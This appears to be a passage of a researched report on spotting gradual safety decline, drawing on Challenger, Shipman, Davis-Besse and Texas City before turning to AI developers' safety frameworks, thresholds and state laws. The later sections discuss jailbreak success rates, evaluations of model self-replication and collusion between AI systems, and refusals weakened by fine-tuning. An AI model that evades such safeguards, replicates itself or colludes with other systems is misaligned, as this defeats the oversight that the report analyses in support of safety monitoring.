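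Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the commissioners that the margin had been a factor of two and a half, because an O-ring had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches of erosion and the worst reading on that type of joint was 0.053. A member of the Commission's staff pointed out that earlier flight reviews had relied on a possible 0.090 inches against a tested 0.095, a margin of about 5%.

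Feynman called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", because people took each safe flight as a reason to lower their standards for the next. In a separate appendix on the shuttle's reliability, he also objected to a claimed "safety factor" of three, which was based on erosion reaching a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He wrote that engineers build a safety factor into a bridge so that it can carry extra load without any damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for cracks. Likewise, the erosion was evidence that nobody fully understood the joint, and the remaining rubber was no basis for predicting how deep the next erosion would be.

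People disagree about why the managers accepted the damage. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, reports that the Commission blamed managers there and at Thiokol. In the Commission's view, they knew or should have known about the danger but did not warn senior officials. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her 1996 book on the launch decision that the managers had mostly followed the rules. They and their engineers investigated each anomaly, found a technical reason to accept it and used that decision as a precedent for the next one. She called this process the normalization of deviance.

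The two accounts suggest different remedies. If managers hid a known danger, NASA needed more honest reporting. If Vaughan is right, honest people following careful procedures can still persuade themselves to accept a much lower standard, so they need a written record of the original one. The documents support parts of both accounts. Engineers at Marshall objected to the joint design from 1977 onwards, and senior officials did not learn of the 1985 launch constraint. But the flight reviews openly record many of the decisions to accept erosion, with calculations attached.

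### When the baseline should move

One good reason to change a baseline is real improvement. Suppose a new safeguard reduces a model's failure rate from 5% to 2%, and the rate then climbs back to 5% over three releases. A developer that still compares with the original 5% would see no problem. With a new baseline of 2%, the increase is more than three standard errors on 1,000 prompts.

Seasonal patterns are another reason to use a moving baseline. A hospital that compares winter infections with a summer baseline will get an alarm every winter. It could compare each month with the same month a year earlier, but that baseline also moves, so a long decline would look no larger than one year's worsening. The hospital can instead estimate a normal level for each calendar month from several stable years and keep those levels fixed.

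The failure rate can also rise without the safeguards getting worse, because people start asking the model for different things or the developer introduces harder test prompts. The developer should then test the same model on the old and new prompts and record the difference, which links the two sets of results. Each link adds error, however. If both sets have 1,000 prompts and failure rates near 5%, one link has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and a chain of four has one of about 2 points. A long chain of links can therefore hide a decline, just as a long chain of drug trials can.

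### A fixed baseline with documented resets

A developer can compare each release with the previous one to catch sudden changes, and with a fixed baseline to catch accumulated ones. Some AI developers have used a related idea to decide when to repeat their tests, basing the trigger on the total change since the last full evaluation.

The developer should test the fixed baseline on more prompts than an ordinary release, because any error in the baseline affects every later comparison. If it tests both on 1,000 prompts, a rate near 5% must change by 1.9 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing the baseline on 10,000 prompts lowers that to 1.4 points.

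The developer may then reset the baseline if it records the reason. After an improvement, it should first confirm the new level on fresh prompts rather than adopt the best reading so far, because the best of many readings is partly luck. If ten releases all have a true failure rate of 5%, the lowest of their readings will be about 3.9% on average, and an unchanged eleventh release will look worse by comparison. When the test or the use changes, the developer should publish the comparison that links the old level to the new one.

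A baseline should be reset only if someone shows that the test or its conditions changed, never just because a reading got worse. Preferably, that person isn't responsible for the release date. The record should give the old and new baselines, the reason for the change and who approved it, and the old series should stay on the same chart. The limit for unacceptable danger should stay fixed when the baseline moves. If NASA had kept such a record for the O-rings, every later flight review would have begun with the original expectation of zero erosion and a list of each time managers had relaxed it.

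## Has slow decline gone unseen behind acceptable readings?

Challenger's managers saw the damage to the O-rings and persuaded themselves to accept it. In other disasters, the people in charge had figures that looked fine, or no figures at all, while safety was getting worse. The reasons nobody noticed differ from case to case, and a better statistical rule would have helped in only some cases.

### Harold Shipman's patients

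Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered his patients, mostly older women, over more than two decades until police arrested him in 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). Shipman's death rate never produced an acceptable reading because nobody calculated it. From at least 1993, the national statistics office and the health service held the necessary records, but in separate datasets that nobody routinely linked to individual doctors.

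Those records contained strong evidence. In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor working for the government's chief medical officer, compared the death certificates signed by Shipman with those signed by other local doctors. He counted only deaths at home or in Shipman's practice. Among patients aged 65 or over, Shipman's total by 1998 was 175 women and 49 men higher than expected. The inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in this age group in 2002.

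Statisticians then tried to work out when monitoring would have raised an alarm. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) plotted yearly deaths among women aged 65 and over on a Shewhart chart. Shipman's figures were above the upper limit in 1993 and from 1995 to 1998, but inside the limits in 1992 and 1994. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a test closely related to CUSUM to deaths among his patients from 1979 to 1997. The test gave an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

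Those two dates are 12 years apart, though the doctor and the method are the same. An analyst has to decide which deaths to count and whose death rate is normal before drawing any chart, and here those decisions mattered more than the choice of chart. Even the 1985 alarm would have been late, since Spiegelhalter and Best describe a woman whom Shipman killed in January 1986 as his 65th victim. According to a review by Ritchie in the *Spectator*, Spiegelhalter claimed in a later book that his model would have stopped the murders by 1984 and saved 175 lives. That claim assumes an alarm would have led quickly to an investigation, and the investigation to an arrest.

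Retrospective claims like these are worth checking against the charts. Mohammed and colleagues also looked at babies who died after heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, whose high death rate later became a national scandal. They write that control charts could have given a basis for action in 1987. In their own charts, however, Bristol is inside the limits for 1984–87 and 1988–90, and above them only for 1991–95. Spiegelhalter and colleagues place the alarm after the publication of a 1991 register of heart operations.

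### How many innocent doctors would the charts have flagged?

The Shipman inquiry commissioned Paul Aylin, Nicky Best and others at Imperial College London to test CUSUM charts on family doctors. Their paper, *Following Shipman* (2003), covers 1,009 of them in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. The table gives their results for two settings of the chart. The last column scales the number of other doctors up to the 27,000 in England and Wales, assuming the five areas were typical.

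| Chart designed to detect a rise of | Doctors flagged, including Shipman | Other doctors flagged, scaled to 27,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 33 | about 860 |
| 4 standard deviations | 12 | about 290 |

According to evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, the alarm for Shipman would have sounded at the stricter setting about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him.

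The stricter setting puts fewer innocent doctors under suspicion but takes longer to raise an alarm. According to *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003), Shipman had about ten more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s, or 1.7 standard deviations above normal. In 1998 he had nearly 40 more, or 6.6 standard deviations. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise of 4 standard deviations subtracts an allowance of 2 each year, so the running sum tends to fall when deaths are only 1.7 above normal. A doctor who killed ten patients a year could therefore go on for a long time without an alarm. The more sensitive setting has an allowance of 1, so the sum would rise by 0.7 a year on average, but 21 more doctors in the five areas would come under suspicion.

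Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, examined five of the 11 other doctors flagged at the stricter setting. These doctors' patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the rate expected for their age and sex. The doctors with the highest rates also had the largest share of deaths in nursing homes, and Billett and colleagues concluded that the five had high rates because they had many nursing-home residents on their lists.

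Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. But in 39 of these cases, the notes contained too little information for either reviewer to say whether they would have signed the death certificate. The investigation was slow and expensive even though it covered only one year for each doctor. Billett and colleagues also admit that the nursing-home explanation is incomplete, because some nursing homes give poor care and nobody knew how many deaths to expect in them.

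Monitoring whole practices instead of single doctors would make detection harder. Suppose four doctors with similar lists share a practice and one of them kills ten patients a year. The number of extra deaths stays the same, but the normal scatter doubles, so the rise is only about 0.85 standard deviations. The standard CUSUM from the run-length table takes more than ten readings on average to detect a rise that small, or more than ten years with annual figures.

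A similar monitoring system for English hospitals began in 2007, when a unit at Imperial College started generating monthly alerts from CUSUM charts of deaths for particular diagnoses and procedures. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* describes these alerts as critical in detecting the problems at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust whose failures led to a public inquiry. This is better evidence than the Shipman studies because the alerts came while the problems were ongoing.

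It is less clear whether the system reduced deaths overall. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, written by the system's operators, reports that the relative risk of death was 38% lower a month after an alert and 52% lower after six months. But the operators estimate that about one alert in five may be due to chance. The death rate would tend to fall after those alerts whatever the hospital did, so they found it hard to identify any effect of the system.

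### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten away the steel. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports the NRC's estimate that no US reactor had come closer to a meltdown since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

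Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, writes that Davis-Besse's published ratings were all green in the first quarter of 2002, the quarter in which it began a shutdown of more than two years. In April 2002, a month after workers found the hole, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment of the previous year, which had rated Davis-Besse one of the best plants in the country.

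None of the indicators measured the condition of the lid. The closest one was coolant leakage, but it counted only leakage from identified sources, and nobody had identified the source of this leak. Even a very sensitive chart of the published indicators would therefore have shown little about the lid. There were signs elsewhere, such as clogged filters in the plant's radiation monitors, which staff had to replace much more often than usual from 1999. A chart of filter changes would probably have shown a clear rise, but without hindsight it is hard to see why anyone would have chosen that indicator in 1998.

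The good ratings also made it less likely that inspectors would find the problem. The NRC's task force, which UCS quotes, found that the agency gave other plants in the region priority for inspectors because it regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. Inspector posts at Davis-Besse stayed vacant for long periods, and in 1999 the plant received significantly fewer inspection hours than comparable plants. Fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which seemed to confirm that the plant was doing well.

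In March 2001 inspectors reported that Davis-Besse was identifying and resolving its problems properly. In August 2002 the NRC told the owner that the reactor could not restart until the owner corrected its programmes for identifying and resolving problems. UCS suspects that the NRC sometimes chose colour ratings to suit the number of inspectors it had available, but describes its evidence as circumstantial and anecdotal. Lochbaum, who prepared the UCS assessment, seems to have softened his view. In *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* (2015), he argues that the rating scheme is not prone to grade inflation, since half of the reactors had failed to get top marks.

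### Texas City

The relevant numbers existed at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. The Baker panel reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its US refineries for evidence that process safety was acceptable, and that other companies did the same.

Meanwhile, as Hopkins reported, the refinery's count of leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase large enough to see without CUSUM. If such events are independent, a yearly count of 399 has a standard deviation of about 20, so the upper limit of a Shewhart chart would be about 459. The 2004 count is more than ten standard deviations above the 2002 count. Even if the true standard deviation were three times as large, the limit would be 579, still below the 2004 count. One year is a poor baseline, and staff may have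 started reporting leaks more diligently, but the rise was large enough to need explaining.

A control chart would have been less useful for another problem at the refinery. The explosion happened after a distillation tower was overfilled during a start-up. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had let the liquid in that tower rise abnormally high in most of its start-ups over the previous five years. On a chart with limits based on those start-ups, the high level would have looked normal. Operators could have recognized it as unsafe only by comparing it with the limit in the written procedure.

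### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how English ambulance services responded to a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. If crews and clerks record times honestly, the number of responses should change smoothly from one minute to the next. Some services' records instead showed a spike just below eight minutes and a sudden drop just above it. The health inspectorate then in place found evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes.

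A trend rule would miss misrecorded response times, as an invented example shows. A service receives 1,000 urgent calls a month, reaches 710 of them within eight minutes and another 60 between eight and nine minutes. If its staff record 45 of those 60 as slightly under eight minutes, the service reports 75.5% instead of 71% and meets the target, although no patient gets an ambulance any sooner. A CUSUM of the reported percentage would show an improvement. To find the misrecording, an auditor would have to look at the individual times, which would show only 15 responses between eight and nine minutes.

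Bevan and Hood distinguish this sort of falsification from two ways in which honest managers adapt to targets. A threshold effect occurs when a target gives poor performers a reason to improve but good performers no reason to stay above it, so the good performers may slip towards it. A ratchet effect occurs when a better result this year leads to a harder target next year, so managers avoid doing much better than necessary.

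Threshold effects are a direct cause of slow decline within the acceptable range. A service that used to reach 90% of urgent calls in time can fall to 76% without missing its target. A control chart with a fixed baseline would detect this decline if the records have not been falsified.

Control charts can create a ratchet effect. If an organisation punishes anyone whose readings cross a control limit, and tightens the limit after each good year, its managers have a reason to avoid good years. The US nuclear industry used the word "ratcheting" when it opposed tighter thresholds for reactor shutdowns. A control chart is less likely to have this effect if a signal leads to an investigation rather than a penalty, and if improvements don't automatically tighten the limits.

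The ambulance target probably did a lot of good too. In 1999 some services reached only about 40% of life-threatening emergencies in time. The target became an important part of the services' public star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported reaching nearly 70%. False corrections explain some of that rise, but probably not most of it.

### The theory that organisations drift

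Some safety researchers think that major accidents usually follow a slow decline. Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known version of this view in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described an organisation's work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the organisation loses control and has an accident. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

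People may not notice how close they are to an accident, because dangerous systems usually have several layers of protection. If a shortcut disables one safeguard, the others still prevent an accident, so the shortcut seems safe. Each group also assumes the other safeguards are intact when it judges its own shortcuts. Accident counts therefore stay low until several layers have weakened. Rasmussen argued that accidents such as the Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl explosion came from this kind of gradual shift toward unsafe practice rather than from a coincidence of independent failures.

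Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, developed the idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his main examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 and killed all 88 people on board after a worn screw mechanism in the tail failed. In 1987 the airline greased this mechanism about every 500 flight hours. By 1996, after several extensions, the interval was eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours. The regulator accepted the extensions, and each new interval looked only modestly longer than the one before.

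In September 1997 mechanics measured the mechanism's wear at 0.040 inches, exactly the permitted maximum, and planned to replace the worn part. Colleagues measured it again a few days later, got 0.033 inches and returned the aircraft to service. The aircraft crashed before the next check, which was due 30 months later. An acceptable reading had hidden a serious decline, partly because staff repeated a borderline test and accepted the better result.

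Critics of drift theory object that someone who knows an aircraft crashed can look back and pick out the decisions that led to the crash. Airlines often lengthen maintenance intervals, usually without harm, but those cases rarely become case studies. Knowing an outcome also changes people's judgements. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events, and those who had been told how an event ended rated that ending as more foreseeable from the facts. Dekker has written at length about this problem, but it is hard to avoid when almost all the case studies begin with an accident.

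The theory is also difficult to refute. If a company under financial pressure has an accident, a researcher can attribute it to drift, and if it doesn't, the researcher can say that the company adapted well or hasn't reached the boundary yet. To test the theory, a researcher would have to name an indicator in advance and predict how it will change under pressure.

Some accidents also follow a sudden change. Rasmussen included the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, an English chemical plant, among his examples of migration. Staff had replaced a cracked reactor with a temporary bypass pipe, without proper design calculations. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. Pressure to keep producing may explain why they installed the pipe in a hurry, but the danger came from that single modification. Checking the pipe's design would have helped much more than charting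 past performance.

Researchers have tested parts of the theory without starting from accidents. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants' ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to those of the successful manager than to those of the failed one. In another task, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take the same risk. These findings support the idea that people learn the wrong lesson from a safe outcome.

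Staats and colleagues (2017) measured a decline in a safety practice rather than reconstructing it after a disaster. In their study of handwashing in hospitals, compliance rose after electronic monitoring began, but the gain later faded. When the monitoring ended, compliance fell below its original level.

Other evidence suggests that financial pressure does not generally erode safety. Around 2000, about half of the US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that earned more by producing more. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with those that were not sold. Output rose at the sold reactors, while the available safety measures did not worsen and some improved. Those measures could have missed something like the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so they don't rule out a hidden decline, but they make it hard to argue that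 pressure for output always erodes safety. It seems more likely that organisations sometimes drift and sometimes improve, so an observer has to measure which is happening.

### Thresholds that worked

The NRC's previous scheme graded each reactor in a few broad areas every 18 to 24 months. Lochbaum (2016), in *Reactor Oversight Process*, considers the quarterly colour scheme far superior because more frequent assessments detect a decline earlier. If a problem appears at a random time, the average wait for the next assessment is a year in a two-yearly scheme and about six weeks in a quarterly one. Lochbaum's favourable judgement is more credible because it comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised the NRC. Lochbaum doesn't measure how soon either scheme detected actual declines, and the quarterly scheme doesn't flag a decline until a reading crosses a threshold.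 The shorter wait is still an advantage, as is the colour scheme's fixed schedule of responses. Under the old scheme, the Dresden plant in Illinois was on the Watch List for about eight of its last ten years.

UCS's best example of success is Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant in Arizona. When its ratings first worsened, the owner blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies. The NRC sent more inspectors, who found more of the events the owner had called isolated, and the ratings fell further. The owner eventually replaced the plant's senior managers, and the new managers reversed the decline. Without an agreed response to each rating, the owner might have explained away the evidence for longer.

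The inspectors deserve more of the credit than the numerical indicators, though. In the scheme's first decade, an average of about 23 of 103 reactors, or 22%, were outside the best column of the Action Matrix each quarter. In 2005, only 0.34% of indicator readings were outside green. With fewer than 20 indicators per plant, those readings could have moved at most about 7% of reactors out of that column. UCS concludes that inspection findings almost exclusively determined the results.

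Lochbaum also compares long shutdowns. Under the old scheme, nearly two reactors a year on average had to close for more than a year while their owners fixed accumulated safety problems. Under the colour scheme, only two did so in 16 years. He accepts that this could mean the NRC had become less strict, but it could also mean that owners and inspectors were catching problems before they accumulated. The fall in scrams and other serious events over the same period makes the second explanation more plausible, although plants may have improved for reasons unrelated to the colour scheme.

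### Which declines would a trend rule have caught?

A trend rule can detect a slow decline only if the readings show it and enough of them are taken before the harm occurs. By that standard, a trend rule would have worked in two of the cases below.

| Case | Data available before the disaster | Would a trend rule have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipman | Death records, if someone had linked them to doctors | Yes, before his arrest, along with many innocent doctors |
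| Texas City | Yearly count of leaks | Yes, by the end of 2004 |
| Davis-Besse | Indicators that did not measure the lid | No |
| Corrected ambulance times | A percentage that falsely improved | No, but an audit of individual times could |
| Alaska Airlines 261 | Wear measurements years apart | No, the checks were too rare |
| Flixborough | No gradual series to monitor | No |

Even in the two successful cases, Shipman and Texas City, an ordinary Shewhart chart would have been enough. It would have flagged Shipman in 1993, five years before his arrest, and the rise in leaks at Texas City was visible in two yearly totals. Getting someone to plot the right numbers and investigate the results was harder. Better monitoring would have had to begin with inspecting the lid directly at Davis-Besse and measuring the screw more often at Alaska Airlines.

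## What thresholds do AI developers use, and what must they report?

AI developers can set thresholds on what a model can do or on how well its safeguards work. A capability threshold might be the point at which a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Developers are trying to build stronger models, so crossing this threshold isn't a failure, but the developer then needs stronger safeguards. Thresholds on behaviour and safeguards are like the 3% limit in the worked series. A model that crosses that limit is answering harmful requests more often, so the developer has to fix something.

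Control charts suit thresholds on behaviour and safeguards better than capability thresholds. They assume that the indicator should stay level, so a chart of hacking skill would signal at almost every release without providing new information. With a capability threshold, the developer mainly needs to test often enough to notice when a model crosses it, and to leave enough margin to get the new safeguards ready. The developer still has to consider capability readings together with those for behaviour and safeguards. If a model always answers 2% of requests for help with hacking but becomes much better at hacking, the danger grows even though the safeguard reading is flat.

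Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which set out the catastrophic risks they measure and how they will respond. Most of these thresholds concern capabilities, and most are stated in words rather than numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote "meaningful uplift" as a typical phrase, meaning real help to somebody planning an attack. Few companies specify how much help is meaningful. OpenAI is more exact about AI systems that speed up AI research. One of its thresholds is reached when, for several months in a row, progress is fast enough that an advance like the one from its model o1 to its successor o3 would take a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

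Safeguard thresholds are even vaguer. In the version of its policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic wanted it to be "highly unlikely" that people with realistic resources could consistently get dangerous help from a model. If a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) works 2% of the time, two engineers could disagree about whether the model meets that standard.

### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

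*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, proposes a scheme that uses both kinds of threshold and borrows from nuclear power and aviation. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the danger, usually a capability score, and a key control indicator is one for how well the protection works. The developer links the two in advance with an if-then rule, so that a certain capability score requires a certain level of protection.

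Their invented example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60% on Cybench (the capability threshold), the developer has to protect it against theft to level 3 on an existing security scale (the safeguard threshold). Together, the two thresholds should keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. That 1% is the risk tolerance, the most risk the developer will accept. Once the developer has fixed any two of these three values, it can use a model of the risk to calculate the third. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, development has to stop until they do.

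For safeguards against misuse, Campos and colleagues suggest a score on a jailbreak test or a monthly count of jailbroken conversations. The monthly count would suit a control chart well if the developer can recognise the jailbreaks. They also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using AI more, because these can raise the risk from a model that hasn't changed.

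The risk tolerance is a fixed baseline. Without one, Campos and colleagues warn, risk can keep rising as models become more capable and safeguards become less and less adequate. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as the US aviation regulator does by accepting less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators do so for AI, Campos and colleagues want companies to publish their own.

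The scheme still allows slow decline inside the limits, and two indicators can worsen at once. Suppose the danger is proportional to a model's hacking score multiplied by the share of harmful requests it answers, and the developer acts if the score reaches 60% or the share reaches 3%. Over several releases the score rises from 50% to 59% and the share from 1.0% to 2.9%. Neither has crossed its threshold, but the danger has grown by a factor of

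(59 × 2.9) / (50 × 1.0) = 3.4

If the developer chose both limits with that combination in mind, and the risk was calculated correctly, it is still below the tolerance. But Campos and colleagues concede that it is still hard to quantify how capabilities relate to risks. A developer unsure of the calculation has good reason to respond before reaching either limit.

### Green, yellow and red in Shanghai

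Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, use three zones instead of pairs. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies these zones to 18 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek.

A red line is an outcome that the framework treats as intolerable. A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it, given where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do. A model below the yellow line is green, and the developer can release it normally but should keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is red, the developer has to stop development or release until it has reduced the risk.

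The researchers tested cyber offence with two kinds of task. In one, a model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In the other, it had to analyse a software weakness and write a working attack by itself. No model crossed the yellow line. For persuasion and manipulation, most models were yellow because they were good at changing opinions. For self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines without supervision, most models were green, but some that reason at length before answering were yellow.

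Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models were yellow for biological and chemical risks. It published that uncertainty instead of choosing a colour, which is a clear improvement on a system that requires a single colour for each model.

According to the report, newer models also had gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion between AI systems. In cyber offence, every model was below the yellow line even as scores got worse, so the zones alone would not have revealed the decline.

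The evidence that safeguards declined is weaker than it sounds. The models came from different companies and varied greatly in size, so the trend may partly depend on which companies had released models most recently. The cyber tasks also measure ability, so a falling score on them could mean that models had become better at hacking while their safeguards stayed the same. To distinguish these two explanations, the researchers would have to track ability and refusals separately within one company's models.

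### What twelve companies have committed to

Stelling and colleagues, who also worked at SaferAI, checked how far companies' frameworks contain such thresholds and monitoring. They assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, using 65 criteria for how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises its decisions. Each criterion got a score from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and two further researchers reviewed all 780 scores.

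In the 2026 revision of the paper, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table shows the criteria that matter most for slow decline.

| What a framework should contain | Companies scoring 10% or less, out of 12 |
|---|---|
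| Capability thresholds with numbers | 8 |
| Thresholds with numbers for safeguards against misuse | 12 |
| A set frequency for repeating capability tests | 7 |
| Checks that safeguards still work | 6 |
| Monitoring of outside changes that raise the risk | 10 |

The second row is the most important because nobody can plot a trend towards a limit that has no number, and no company scored more than 10% for quantifying its misuse safeguards. Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of what they were looking for. Their finding seems slightly too harsh, since xAI's framework at the time included the limit of 1 in 20 answered queries described earlier.

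The overall scores should be read with some caution. The criteria come from SaferAI's own scheme, so a company with a different but sensible approach would lose marks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third with 24%. The assessors read only the frameworks, so a company that monitors its models carefully but publishes little about it would score badly. They checked whether a threshold exists, not whether it is strict enough. These limits don't much affect the finding about numbers, because anyone can look for numbers in the frameworks.

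Some companies' policies allow the standard itself to move. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to justify a release by arguing that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

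These clauses have a reasonable basis, because one careful company can't prevent much harm by withholding dangerous help that is already freely available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argues that static thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But a standard that depends on competitors changes when they do, so the whole industry can drift together. A company could reduce this problem by publishing the absolute level of risk alongside its comparison with competitors.

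Companies have also rewritten their thresholds. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The third version refers to "historical rates" instead and gives no number. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. In August, it dropped those thresholds from the final version of the framework.

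Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have learned that its first thresholds were poorly chosen, and may not have changed its internal practice at all. But neither company published a clear justification, so an outsider can't tell a better threshold from a weaker one.

### Retesting after enough has changed

A developer also needs a rule for when to repeat its tests. If it repeats them only when a single update seems large, it may never repeat them during a long series of small updates. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by counting the total change since the last full assessment. A fourfold rise in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) triggered a new assessment, as did six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

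Suppose a developer must run a new full assessment once effective compute has grown fourfold since the last one, and each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The total growth is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times after two releases, 3.4 times after three and 5.1 times after four, so the fourth release triggers a new assessment. If the developer instead compared each release only with its predecessor, the growth would be 1.5 times every time and the rule would never trigger a new assessment.

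Only Anthropic received 100% for how often it tests. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Microsoft commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months, partly to find out what later fine-tuning and new tools have added to their abilities.

These triggers are mainly designed to catch growing capabilities. A small amount of extra training can weaken a model's refusals while hardly changing its effective compute. A time limit would still lead to a retest, but the retest would reveal the damage only if it also covered safeguards. Campos and colleagues want developers to measure both capabilities and safeguards repeatedly, during training and after release.

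The Anthropic policy did have a separate rule for safeguards on its more dangerous models. It required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a deployed system was still within the accepted range of risk, and to review the system's performance "on a reasonable cadence". This rule was closer to a control chart than anything else in the twelve frameworks, but "reasonable" left the frequency open, and the company could choose a range that was far too wide.

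Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version in February 2026, removing its promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. The pause was the old policy's strongest response to a bad result, and even a good explanation doesn't make up for losing it.

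OpenAI's framework, in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, commits the company to halt further development if a model reaches the highest level, Critical, without sufficient safeguards. Safeguards against misuse are meant to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and limit some access to vetted users, but the framework doesn't set a measurable limit for any of these aims. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

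Google DeepMind is vaguer about what happens after release. The second version of its framework said the company *would* update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, through further adversarial testing and revised threat models. The third version says it *may* do so "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The company doesn't commit to testing safeguards at regular intervals, so a gradual weakening would have to become noticeable in ordinary monitoring before anyone was obliged to investigate it.

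### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law largely follows the other two and requires developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

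California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover the models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires an independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Both laws require an assessment of the model a developer is releasing, but they don't require the developer to use the same test on successive models or to report earlier results beside the new ones.

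The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

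The law requires a framework to describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't mention thresholds for safeguards, and requires only that the developer review whether the safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model could become steadily worse at refusing requests about ordinary fraud without affecting anything the developer has to report.

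A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The summary must be machine-readable so that others can verify the claims more easily. This would also help people track results across successive reports, but a developer can meet the requirement while using a completely different test for each model, which would make the results impossible to compare.

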